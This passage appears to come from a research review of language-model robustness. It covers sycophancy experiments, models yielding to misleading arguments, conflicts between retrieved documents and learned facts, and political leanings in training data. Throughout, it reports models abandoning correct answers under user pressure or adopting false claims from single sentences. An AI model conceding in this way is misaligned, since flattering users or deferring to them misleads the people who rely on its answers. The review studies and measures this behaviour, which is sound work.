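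GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and 27.32% after three turns of misleading argument. The second figure is a share of all the questions, although the paper describes it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its initially correct answers on the knowledge questions, but only 12% on the safety questions. The average across all nine models was 79% for knowledge and 52% for safety. For some small models the two rates were almost the same, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which gave up 97% on knowledge and 94% on safety.

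GPT-4o's answers on safety were also harder to change when they were wrong. When its first answer was wrong, it accepted the right one in 85% of cases on knowledge but only 26% on safety.

The models may have kept more safety answers because they were surer of them. They got 70% of the safety questions right at the start, compared with 39% of the knowledge questions, and some correct answers to hard exam questions must have been guesses. The results for individual subjects support this explanation. In biology, models started with 61% correct and lost 55% of those answers, while in physics they started with 23% correct and lost 75%. Across the 13 subjects, the correlation between initial accuracy and the share lost is about −0.76. (These averages appear to include versions of Llama that the researchers had retrained, since they are lower than the averages for the nine original models.)

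Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to exclude uncertain answers by keeping only the 1,236 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. The questions covered general facts, medical research and whether a post was hateful. The researchers then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. Their robustness score is 100% minus the percentage of questions on which a model started right and ended wrong. A question that the model got wrong from the start therefore counts as robust, which inflates the score on subjects where the model is often wrong.

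The first three numeric columns show robustness by subject. The last three show averages over subjects and persuasion strategies, for a smaller set of questions on which each model had been persuaded at least once.

| Model | Facts | Medicine | Hate speech | Before fine-tuning | With an instruction to resist | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
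| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Medicine was the least robust subject for five of the six models. Scores on hate speech varied most, from 5% to 88%, so its rank among the subjects depends on the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training explains the high scores. GPT-4o-mini may also have had an advantage on every subject, because a closely related model selected the questions.

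Each model was fine-tuned on 400 examples in which it recognised a persuasive tactic and kept the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral improved greatly, but the Llama models and the smaller Qwen hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's own service and the rest with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This difference can't explain why Mistral improved and the Llama models did not, because both were trained with QLoRA. For both Llama models, a sentence in the system prompt telling them to keep correct answers helped more than the training did.

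Training a model to resist misleading arguments can also make it reject valid corrections. Tan and colleagues used preference optimization to train Llama 3.1 8B to reject misleading arguments, without training it to accept valid corrections. Afterward, the model abandoned under 1% of its correct safety answers, down from 94%, but it also corrected only 1% of its wrong ones when the user was right, down from 72%. When they added examples of accepting valid corrections, the model abandoned 14% of its correct safety answers and corrected 70% of its wrong ones. This balanced training protected factual answers much less well, and the model abandoned 74% of its correct answers to knowledge questions.

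### Sycophancy on facts, opinions and moral questions

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user. In 2023, Perez and colleagues measured it at scale, and Sharma and colleagues traced it to the human preference data used in post-training. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared it across topics in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. A simulated user asked a question neutrally, then pressed the model for three turns to endorse a particular answer. The table shows how often a model that did not endorse that answer at first endorsed it at the end.

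| Kind of question | Example | Ended by endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | The capital of France | 1.3% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | The exact number of stars in a particular galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Whether abortion should be legal | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where several clues are needed to refute the user | Which pet the Dane owns | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath or a slow walk this evening | 77.0% |

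The kind of question explained about 3.5 times as much of the variation as the choice of model did. Models gave in more often on hard puzzles than on abortion or gun policy, so the table doesn't support a simple rule that they hold facts firmly and opinions loosely. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about those they could not. Yang and colleagues call the second kind of concession *deference*, in which a model follows a user who sounds certain because it has no answer it can check. When allowed to reason at length, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and stopped conceding altogether. GPT-4o's poor result on exam questions fits this pattern, since it could not reliably answer many of them.

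Longer reasoning had less consistent effects on personal choices, where there is nothing to verify. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's choice in 25% of conversations, down from 44%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90%. High rates are hard to count as failures here. If someone asks whether to take a bath or a walk and keeps saying they would like the bath, their preference is a good reason to recommend the bath.

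The policy questions covered abortion, euthanasia, guns, immigration and online speech, and the user pressed for conservative and progressive positions equally often. Results ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yang and colleagues attribute the resistance to training in political neutrality. Their measure counts moves from a neutral answer to endorsement as well as changes of side. A low rate therefore shows that a model withheld its endorsement, but the model may have had no position of its own to defend. The 13.1% figure combines the five topics, so it can't show whether euthanasia differs from the others.

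Yang and colleagues included only five moral scenarios. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a position one to six points away from the model's initial judgement. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards that position when it was at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away.

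Wang and Koch repeated the test on 17 factual questions with four models. Distance had no significant effect on three of the models, and Qwen 3.7 Max did not move towards the wrong answer at all. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgement. But 17 questions are too few to rule out an effect on factual questions. Each question also had only two possible answers, so an argument for a position halfway between them made little sense.

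### Topic or question format?

Studies that compare topics often use a different question format for each one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy across the stages of training, with separate tests for facts, opinions and moral questions. The test for facts measures the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones when the user objects. The test for opinions measures how often the model agrees with a view the user has expressed. In the moral test, the model reads a person's account of a conflict and says who was in the wrong, and its answer counts as sycophantic if it absolves someone whom an online community blamed. A higher score on opinions than on facts could therefore come from the difference between the tests.

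The answer format can even reverse the order of the subjects. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same questions and arguments, but asked the models to give a confidence score with every answer. Qwen2.5 7B's robustness on facts fell slightly, from 57.9% to 52.9%, but its robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, taking hate speech from its most robust subject to its least robust.

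The wording of the pressure also affects how models respond. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when they asked a question. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports a test with 568 factual questions, four types of objection and five paraphrases of each type. An earlier version had found that the types differed in their effect on a small Llama model, but that result depended on the particular sentences used and disappeared across the paraphrases.

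Yang and colleagues avoided these problems in their logic puzzles by writing two questions for each puzzle. They kept the clues and the style of pressure the same and varied only how many clues a model needed to refute the user. All eight models gave in more often on the question that required more clues, by 7 to 43 percentage points. An equally well-controlled comparison of women's rights and euthanasia would need questions of the same form, answers that the model initially gives with equal confidence, and opposing arguments of equal strength. The last condition may be impossible to meet, since the case against equal pay is weaker than the case against euthanasia.

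### Persuasion or compliance?

A model may change its answer because of the argument's content or because it tends to agree with whoever is speaking. If the content matters, good arguments should change answers more often than bare assertions do.

Arguments and appeals often sway models no more than a plain statement of the wrong answer. Among the seven open models that Tan and colleagues tested, a user who simply repeated the wrong answer overturned 76% of correct answers. No type of argument did better, and emotional appeals overturned only 66%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text. A bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what other people think. Yang and colleagues found lower success rates, with 15.0% for plain repetition, 12.9% for fallacies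 and 13.2% for emotional framing. In their experiment, 84% of the final concessions first appeared after the user's first push, before the pressure had built up.

The evidence from Yang and colleagues is weaker than it looks, because they compared repetition only with fallacies and emotional statements, and a model that ignores bad arguments may still respond to good ones. Tan and colleagues' logical and evidence-based arguments overturned 40% to 41% of correct answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, against 32% for repetition. SWAY also cites 2025 work in which rebuttals that cited sources were the most effective. More capable models seem to respond to the content of an argument, but for the two GPT-4o models repetition alone had about four-fifths of the effect. Tan and colleagues' arguments also supported false answers and sometimes cited invented evidence, so responding to their content was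 not always an improvement.

Wang and Koch's moral dilemma experiments point more towards persuasion. If the models were only agreeing, they would move a similar fraction of the way towards any position, but they moved proportionally less towards distant ones. Adjusting for argument quality, as rated by another model, changed the effect of distance by at most 19%, so weaker arguments for distant positions do not explain most of it. The models also gave more weight to the same position when Wang and Koch presented it as the model's own earlier answer.

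A model's later behaviour may also show whether it changed its view or only agreed out of politeness. A model that was only being polite has less reason to act on the new position in a separate task. In Geng and colleagues' debates, GPT-5 changed 55% of its stated positions and 41% of its choices in tasks, which suggests it wasn't only being polite. But the debate was still in its context when it made those choices, so it could also have been following the direction of the conversation.

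### Changes that would have happened anyway

Some answers change because the model never gave them reliably. Huang and Cai (2026) measured this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wrote a first verdict for the model on a moral account, such as one by a person who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. In an early, partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B, the verdict flipped with a probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark. An opposing opinion raised this by 0.24, to about 0.70. Without the neutral remark for comparison, the full 0.70 would have looked like the effect of disagreement.

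The control matters less for a model with steadier answers. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability of Hermes 3, a finished assistant, from 0.12 to 0.94. But Huang and Cai supply the first verdict themselves, so the model may also flip because it is returning to the answer it would have given on its own.

As a control, Wang and Koch included trials that reminded the model of its earlier answer without giving an argument. This is close to asking again, although the reminder may make the model more likely to keep its answer. Huang and Zhang's control replays a conversation with the objection deleted. The other main experiments lack such a control. Geng and colleagues report none, and in the simplest condition used by Tan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the user still presses for an answer. Huang, Kwak and An's baseline also contains persuasive messages.

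The chance flips described in the first section could therefore account for some of these results. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would flip about as often as Claude 4 Sonnet did in debates (24.9%), even if the debates had no effect. Chance alone normally flips at most 50% of answers, too few to explain GPT-5's 72.7% under persuasion, but the limit could be higher for these questions. The researchers chose questions on which two models had disagreed, which favours cases where a model happened to give its less usual answer and would tend to switch back when asked again.

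The reading experiments partly show how much the models' answers vary by chance, because the models answered the same 51 questions after every text. GPT-5 changed none of its stated answers after researching five of the 14 texts on the web. Its political views therefore hardly vary by chance, and the text must have caused most of the changes in the 31% of answers that differed after it read *Mandate for Leadership 2025*.

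GPT-5's choices in tasks were less steady than its stated positions. Averaged over all 14 texts, research changed 9.9% of its choices but only 1.7% of its stated positions. Reading changed 10.1% of its choices, almost the same share as research, so much of that figure may be background variation. The debates and persuasion attempts don't allow a similar check, because another model argued for the other side in all of them.

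## Experiments on conflicts between documents and learned facts

A document can challenge a model's view without any argument, just by contradicting it. Researchers have studied this mainly with facts, because a model that searches the web often retrieves pages that contradict what it learned in training. The standard experiment works like the persuasion experiments. Researchers ask, for example, who directed *The Dark Knight*, record the model's answer, add a document that names somebody else, and ask again.

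The second answer can match the first, match the document or match neither. A common summary is the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + document's answers)

If a model keeps its answer on 20 questions out of 100, adopts the document's answer on 60 and gives a third answer on the other 20, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%. The ratio measures robustness but excludes the third answers, which are common in some of these experiments.

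### Swapped names and fluent passages

The two best-known experiments seem to contradict each other. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept the answers they had learned, even when a passage contradicted them. The researchers fine-tuned Google's language model T5 to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in each passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered that America had fought Germany. A version fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the new name more than half the time. A version fine-tuned on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

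Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models nearly always followed the document. They asked ChatGPT to write a new passage supporting each false answer. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace, museums and the seat of government. The memorization ratio measures how often a model kept its learned answer rather than switching to the document's. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2 had the highest ratio of the eight models, at 15.8%.

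The two teams used different models, so comparing their results proves little. But Xie and colleagues also tested their own models on text with swapped names, and the models tended to keep their answers, especially the three commercial ones. In one example, the altered text named London as the capital of the USA and mentioned its Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The rest of the sentence still pointed to the right city. A passage written from scratch has no such clues, which accounts for much of the contradiction between the two teams' results.

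A model may also reject a false claim because it is absurd. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on questions the models had answered correctly. The models chose a false answer 52% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, when it was in the same category as the true one. That fell to 20% to 29% when the false answer came from a different category. The models also followed a full paragraph less often than a single sentence, perhaps because elaborating an absurd claim makes the absurdity more obvious.

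Fine-tuning explains another part of the result from Longpre and colleagues. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions the model had seen in fine-tuning, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio was also higher when the fine-tuning passages were less relevant to the questions, since a model learns to rely less on such passages. When the researchers added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, the ratio on previously seen questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A model can therefore learn a general habit of relying on documents or ignoring them, which affects every fact, however firmly the model holds it.

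### What a changed answer shows

A model that repeats a false document may have changed its view, or it may only be treating the question as a reading comprehension exercise. A test by Xie and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they gave ChatGPT an irrelevant passage, it chose its original answer only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72% of the time. ChatGPT had previously repeated these original answers when shown a supporting passage, and nothing in the irrelevant passage contradicted them. Much of the yielding in these experiments may therefore come from an assumption that the answer should be in the text.

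When the context contained one passage supporting the model's own answer and one supporting a false answer, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. Xie and colleagues call this a confirmation bias. ChatGPT's 43% doesn't show such a bias because it is below half, although the figure rose to 63% with two passages on each side. Shortening one side's passage to a bare statement of its answer gives better evidence. ChatGPT chose the false answer 57% of the time when a full passage supported it and 19% when only a bare statement did. Shortening the passage for the model's own answer made almost no difference, so an answer the model already held needed less support in the context.

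The order of the passages mattered too. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came second. A test that used only one order would have made the model's reliance on learned facts look either very weak or very strong.

These conflicts are also artificial. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that documents retrieved for real claims seldom contradict what a model has learned, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject documents.

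### One sentence in three situations

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier researchers mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees only the document. In the second, its own answer is also in the context. In the third, the instructions specify which source to trust.

The experiment used 450 facts from PopQA, divided into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The obscure group ranged from 27 to 373 views, the middle group from 379 to 2,864, and the famous group from 2,893 to 492,490. Each document was a single sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The experiment used no system prompt.

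For the second situation, Jeripity Venkata tried two methods. The first reminded the model of its answer in the same message as the false sentence. The second placed the model's answer in the conversation as its own earlier turn, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | After its own turn | After its own turn, obscure facts | After its own turn, famous facts |
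|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The first column shows that a false document doesn't need to be long or well argued to mislead a model. One sentence was enough for four of the five models, presumably because it contained no clue to the right answer. Llama resisted more, and some of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

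Claude followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when the sentence stood alone and 85.1% of the time when Claude had already committed to an answer. The weights were the same both times, so the greater resistance came from the context. The commitment may not be the only cause, because only the second prompt warned that the new source disagreed. A model told of a disagreement may weigh the two sides more carefully even if it hasn't committed to either.

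DeepSeek gave the document's answer in 53.4% of its replies. Another 25.5% matched neither the document's answer nor the model's own, so DeepSeek kept its own answer only about 21% of the time and was less robust than the 53.4% alone suggests.

### What popularity does to the odds

Jeripity Venkata estimated the effect of popularity with a logistic regression for each model, using the answers given after the model's own turn. For Claude, the coefficient was −0.391 per unit of log popularity. If *p* is the probability of following the document, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

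odds for the famous fact = odds for the obscure fact × e^(−0.391 × difference in log page views)

Having about 2.7 times as many page views, which is one unit on the natural log scale, multiplies the odds by e^(−0.391) = 0.68, a cut of about a third.

If an obscure fact has 100 monthly views and a famous one has 100,000, the natural logs of their views differ by 6.9, so the odds that Claude follows the document are multiplied by e^(−0.391 × 6.9) = 0.067 for the famous fact. If Claude follows the document on the obscure fact 95.3% of the time, the odds are 0.953 / 0.047, or about 20 to 1. For the famous fact they fall to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%. The same calculation gives 77% for a fact with 10,000 views. The observed rate for the famous group, which starts at 2,893 views, was 71.7%. This lies between the two predictions, so the coefficient fits the data reasonably well.

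The coefficients for the other models ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Gemini had the largest, but its rates barely differed between groups, and its effect stopped being statistically significant when the analysis counted answers that matched neither source. (An analysis of all five models together gives −0.92, which seems much larger. Dividing it by ln 10 gives −0.40, so that analysis probably measured popularity in powers of ten.)

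Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern by counting how often each subject appeared in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. The share of questions on which the models followed the document was 9 to 14 percentage points lower for the most frequent third of subjects than for the least frequent third. Making the false answer absurd lowered the share by 28 to 46 points, so the document's content mattered more than the subject's popularity.

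Popularity may also be a proxy for whether the model knew the fact at all. With no document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, and they presumably missed more of the obscure ones. A document should override a guess more easily than a known fact. When Jeripity Venkata reminded Llama of its answer, the model followed the false sentence on 83% of the facts it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference, but three of them followed nearly every false sentence in that test, which left little room for a difference to appear. The main regressions do not control for whether the first answer was correct, so they can't show whether popularity makes a model less likely to abandon a fact it knows.

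### Instructions about which source to trust

In the third situation, Jeripity Venkata used 100 of the facts and changed only the instructions. When instructed to use only the document, the models followed it essentially every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document on about 5 of the 100 facts, Gemini on 6, Llama on 41 and DeepSeek on 63.

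These counts come from the published rates for each popularity group. The overall rates in the paper are higher (7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini). The two sets agree only if the overall rates exclude replies that matched neither answer. If so, about 34 of Claude's 100 replies and 49 of Gemini's matched neither. Some of these may have been correct, because the scoring ignored names shorter than six letters. The instruction clearly stopped these models from repeating the document, but it's less clear how often they returned to their original answer.

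Under this instruction, Llama still followed the document more often on obscure facts (56%) than on famous ones (27%). Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads mainly draw on learned facts, while others mainly draw on the context.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that GPT-5.2, when told to answer from its own knowledge with a passage in view, often failed to set the passage aside. The study used questions such as whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, which have two or more acceptable answers. An answer counted as the model's own only if the model gave it consistently across several wordings and rejected the alternative. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly,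 and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

The difference between 33.7% and GPT-5.5's results could come from the model, the stronger warning about errors, the use of real passages instead of single sentences, or the questions themselves. When a question has several defensible answers, a model has less reason to reject a document that supports a different one. In that respect, these questions resemble contested policies more than questions about film directors do. Sun and colleagues tried instructions of different strengths, and plausible contradictions still did the most damage.

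Even when told to use only the document, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted what it had learned than on passages that agreed with it. The near-perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found may therefore depend on short, simple documents.

### Facts that change or are in dispute

Popularity is a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, but not to whether the texts agreed. Nearly every text that names the director of *The Dark Knight* names Christopher Nolan, while texts about a country's prime minister name different people depending on when they were written.

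Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested whether this kind of disagreement affects how a model responds to documents, using editing records to estimate the disagreement. They classed a fact as changing if editors had revised it repeatedly in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. To find disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for cases where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. They removed likely vandalism and had people check the resulting questions. The final set had 2,500 stable facts, 2,495 changing ones and 694 disputed ones.

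The researchers expected results for changing and disputed facts to differ from those for stable ones, but were surprised that models switched to the document's answer most often on stable facts. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of cases in which the model switched to the document's answer, and the second is the share in which it kept its own.

| Model | Stable facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
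|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% / 6.2% | 61.0% / 9.4% | 63.8% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% / 5.4% | 51.6% / 7.0% | 62.5% / 6.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% / 6.9% | 44.8% / 7.5% | 59.5% / 7.4% |

Marjanović and colleagues then compared predictors of how far a document shifted Llama 2's answers on the changing facts. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with the shift, while the correlation for popularity was only about 0.10 in absolute value. The number of edits was also the strongest predictor in a regression that included both, although the regression explained just 14% of the variation.

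These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they first appear. Llama 2 switched to the document's answer 17 percentage points less often on changing facts than on stable ones, but it kept its own answer only 3 points more often. In most of the remaining cases, it gave a third answer or had already agreed with the document. The models had also learned few of these facts, since only 7% to 13% of their answers were correct before they saw a document. A model without a learned answer may fail to adopt the document's answer because it has trouble finding it in the passage, and passages about changing facts could be harder to read if they mention several office-holders or dates.

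The disputed facts may also differ from the stable facts in ways unrelated to disagreement, because they came from different articles and another language model wrote the questions.

### Frequency and agreement as predictors

Jeripity Venkata tested both properties on the 450 PopQA facts and got the opposite result. Popularity, or how often a subject attracts readers, predicted resistance to the document, while how often editors revised the subject's record had no detectable effect (a coefficient of 0.02, with *p* = 0.89). The two properties were uncorrelated (−0.002).

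The paper's explanation is that the two datasets contain different kinds of facts. A film's director doesn't change, so edits to the film's record reflect routine maintenance, while edits to a fact about a prime minister can reflect real change. This can't be the full explanation, because Marjanović and colleagues also took their stable and changing facts from PopQA. But they selected facts with several edits, which a sample stratified by popularity would mostly miss.

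The difference in how the two studies counted edits probably matters more. Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to a single fact, such as who somebody's father is. Jeripity Venkata counted changes to the subject's whole entry, so a politician whose page is edited often would score high even if nobody had ever changed the father's name. That count is a very weak measure of whether sources agree on the fact in question, so its failure to predict resistance doesn't show that agreement is unimportant.

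The studies also differed in their models and situations. One used models with about 7 billion parameters that received only a document, while the other used much larger models that had already given an answer. In the larger models, popularity had little effect when the sentence appeared alone, except in Llama. The conflicting results on edits and popularity could therefore both be correct, each under its own study's conditions.

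### How persuadable a model is about one subject

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in a model's confidence. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured these with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A document's *persuasion score* is

persuasion = KL( answers with this document ‖ answers averaged over all documents )

and a subject's *susceptibility* is the average persuasion score of all the documents tested on it.

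Suppose a model is asked whether two people are friends or enemies. It gives "friends" an average probability of 0.5 for Susie and Alia, whom it has never encountered, and a sentence about a hug raises this to 0.9. The persuasion score is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37. For Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, the same sentence might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, for a score of 0.04. The score measures the size of the change, not its direction, so a document that strengthens the model's existing answer also counts as persuasive.

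Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often a subject and its answer appeared near each other in that text instead of relying on page views. They compared real subjects with invented ones across 122 kinds of question. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility on 73 kinds when the question was open and on 61 when it was yes-or-no. The correlation between susceptibility and the count in the training text was −0.23. This is the most direct evidence that exposure in pretraining makes a fact more robust, but the relationship is weak. Susceptibility varied widely among rare subjects and was seldom high among very common ones.

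Subjects with more distinct answers to the same question also tended to be less susceptible. This resembles the result for changing facts, but subjects with many recorded answers are usually well known, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of familiarity.

The closest these tests came to measuring a stance was in judging whether famous pairs were friends or enemies. Pythia's answers were less susceptible to context for enemies than for friends on the two wordings that Du and colleagues report. Whether two characters are enemies is partly a matter of interpretation, but books and articles about them mostly agree, whereas those about a contested policy do not.

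### From facts to stances

People often discuss both euthanasia and equal pay, but they disagree about euthanasia, while few openly oppose equal pay. If frequent exposure makes a model's views more stable and disagreement makes them less stable, the two effects oppose each other for euthanasia but not for equal pay. Frequency alone therefore can't explain why models answer more consistently about women's rights than about euthanasia, but the level of agreement might.

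The experiments on facts only partly support this reasoning. Disagreement did not make it easier for a document to change a model's answer, and Marjanović and colleagues found that it made a change less likely. Their evidence is too indirect to show that the same is true of stances, since the models mostly had no correct answer to defend. If it were true, a disputed policy would be harder to shift, and frequency and disagreement would both predict robustness.

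Disagreement in training text is more clearly linked to how consistently a model answers than to how much a document affects its answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes how conflicting knowledge inside a model leads it to give different answers to different prompts. But when Marjanović and colleagues sampled each answer ten times, they found no correlation (0.003) between how much the answers varied and how much effect a document had. A model could likewise give different answers about abortion depending on the wording of the question, without being any more likely to adopt the position of an article it reads.

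Documents also play a different role for stances than for facts. A sentence that names a film's director is evidence about who directed it, and a user who supplies the sentence probably wants the model to use it. An article against euthanasia gives reasons that a reader can accept or reject, and a good summary of the debate would include the other side. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of contradictory search results, accordingly treats conflicting opinions as a separate category. A model that responds to the euthanasia article by setting out both positions has not necessarily lost its stance, but a memorization ratio would exclude its answer.

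Models seem to follow political texts less readily than factual statements. GPT-5.5 adopted a false answer after one sentence 98.4% of the time. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated political positions after reading long texts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models were different and the political texts were not written to answer the survey questions.

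A closer comparison would use equally short documents for facts and policies, with the same instructions about which source to trust. It would also measure how often each policy appears in the training text and how evenly that text splits for and against it. Even then, debated topics often differ from facts in other ways, including how developers train assistants to discuss them. Researchers who control the training documents can separately vary how often a claim appears and how much the documents agree on it.

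## Studies of political content in training text

In 2024, Ceron and colleagues found similar political leanings across models and suspected that similar pretraining text was one cause. They could not check this because developers rarely publish that text. The revised 2026 version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examines the question using OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose training texts are public and do not overlap.

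### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The collections are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining collection and about 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers non-political text, such as recipes and football reports, as well as political text that takes no clear side.

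| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
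| DPO data | OLMo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of pretraining documents lean left or right, compared with 2.5% of post-training documents. The political text in post-training is also more skewed toward one side.

The real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled most of the rest neutral. It also applied American political categories to every document, since its instructions gave "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left.

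As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these pages in the three collections that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets were classified as left-leaning, so the share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of pages.

### Scoring documents and models on the same issues

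A ratio of left to right doesn't show what the text favours on any particular issue. Ceron and colleagues therefore scored both the documents and the models on eight policies: expanded environmental protection, an expanded welfare state, a liberal society (civil rights and equality), an open foreign policy, a liberal economic policy, a restrictive financial policy (less public spending and debt), a restrictive migration policy, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy, and the score for a collection is

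stance of the text = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

An appendix table gives the counts for an older version of Dolma, and its column names date from the previous generation of OLMo. That version has 1,513 documents in favor of environmental protection and 376 against, so the stance is 1,137 / 1,889 = 0.60. It has 1,310 documents in favor of law and order and 1,774 against, so the stance is −464 / 3,084 = −0.15.

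Each model answered the 239 questionnaire statements from the 2024 survey in the same six versions, with 12 instructions for each version and 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The average of these answers is the model's response to the statement, and the average of its responses within a policy is the signed stance score described in the first section.

All six collections leaned the same way on each policy. The models mostly supported environmental protection, the welfare state, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed a liberal economic policy, a restrictive financial policy and a restrictive migration policy. The next table shows how closely each model's eight scores matched those of its training text.

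| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
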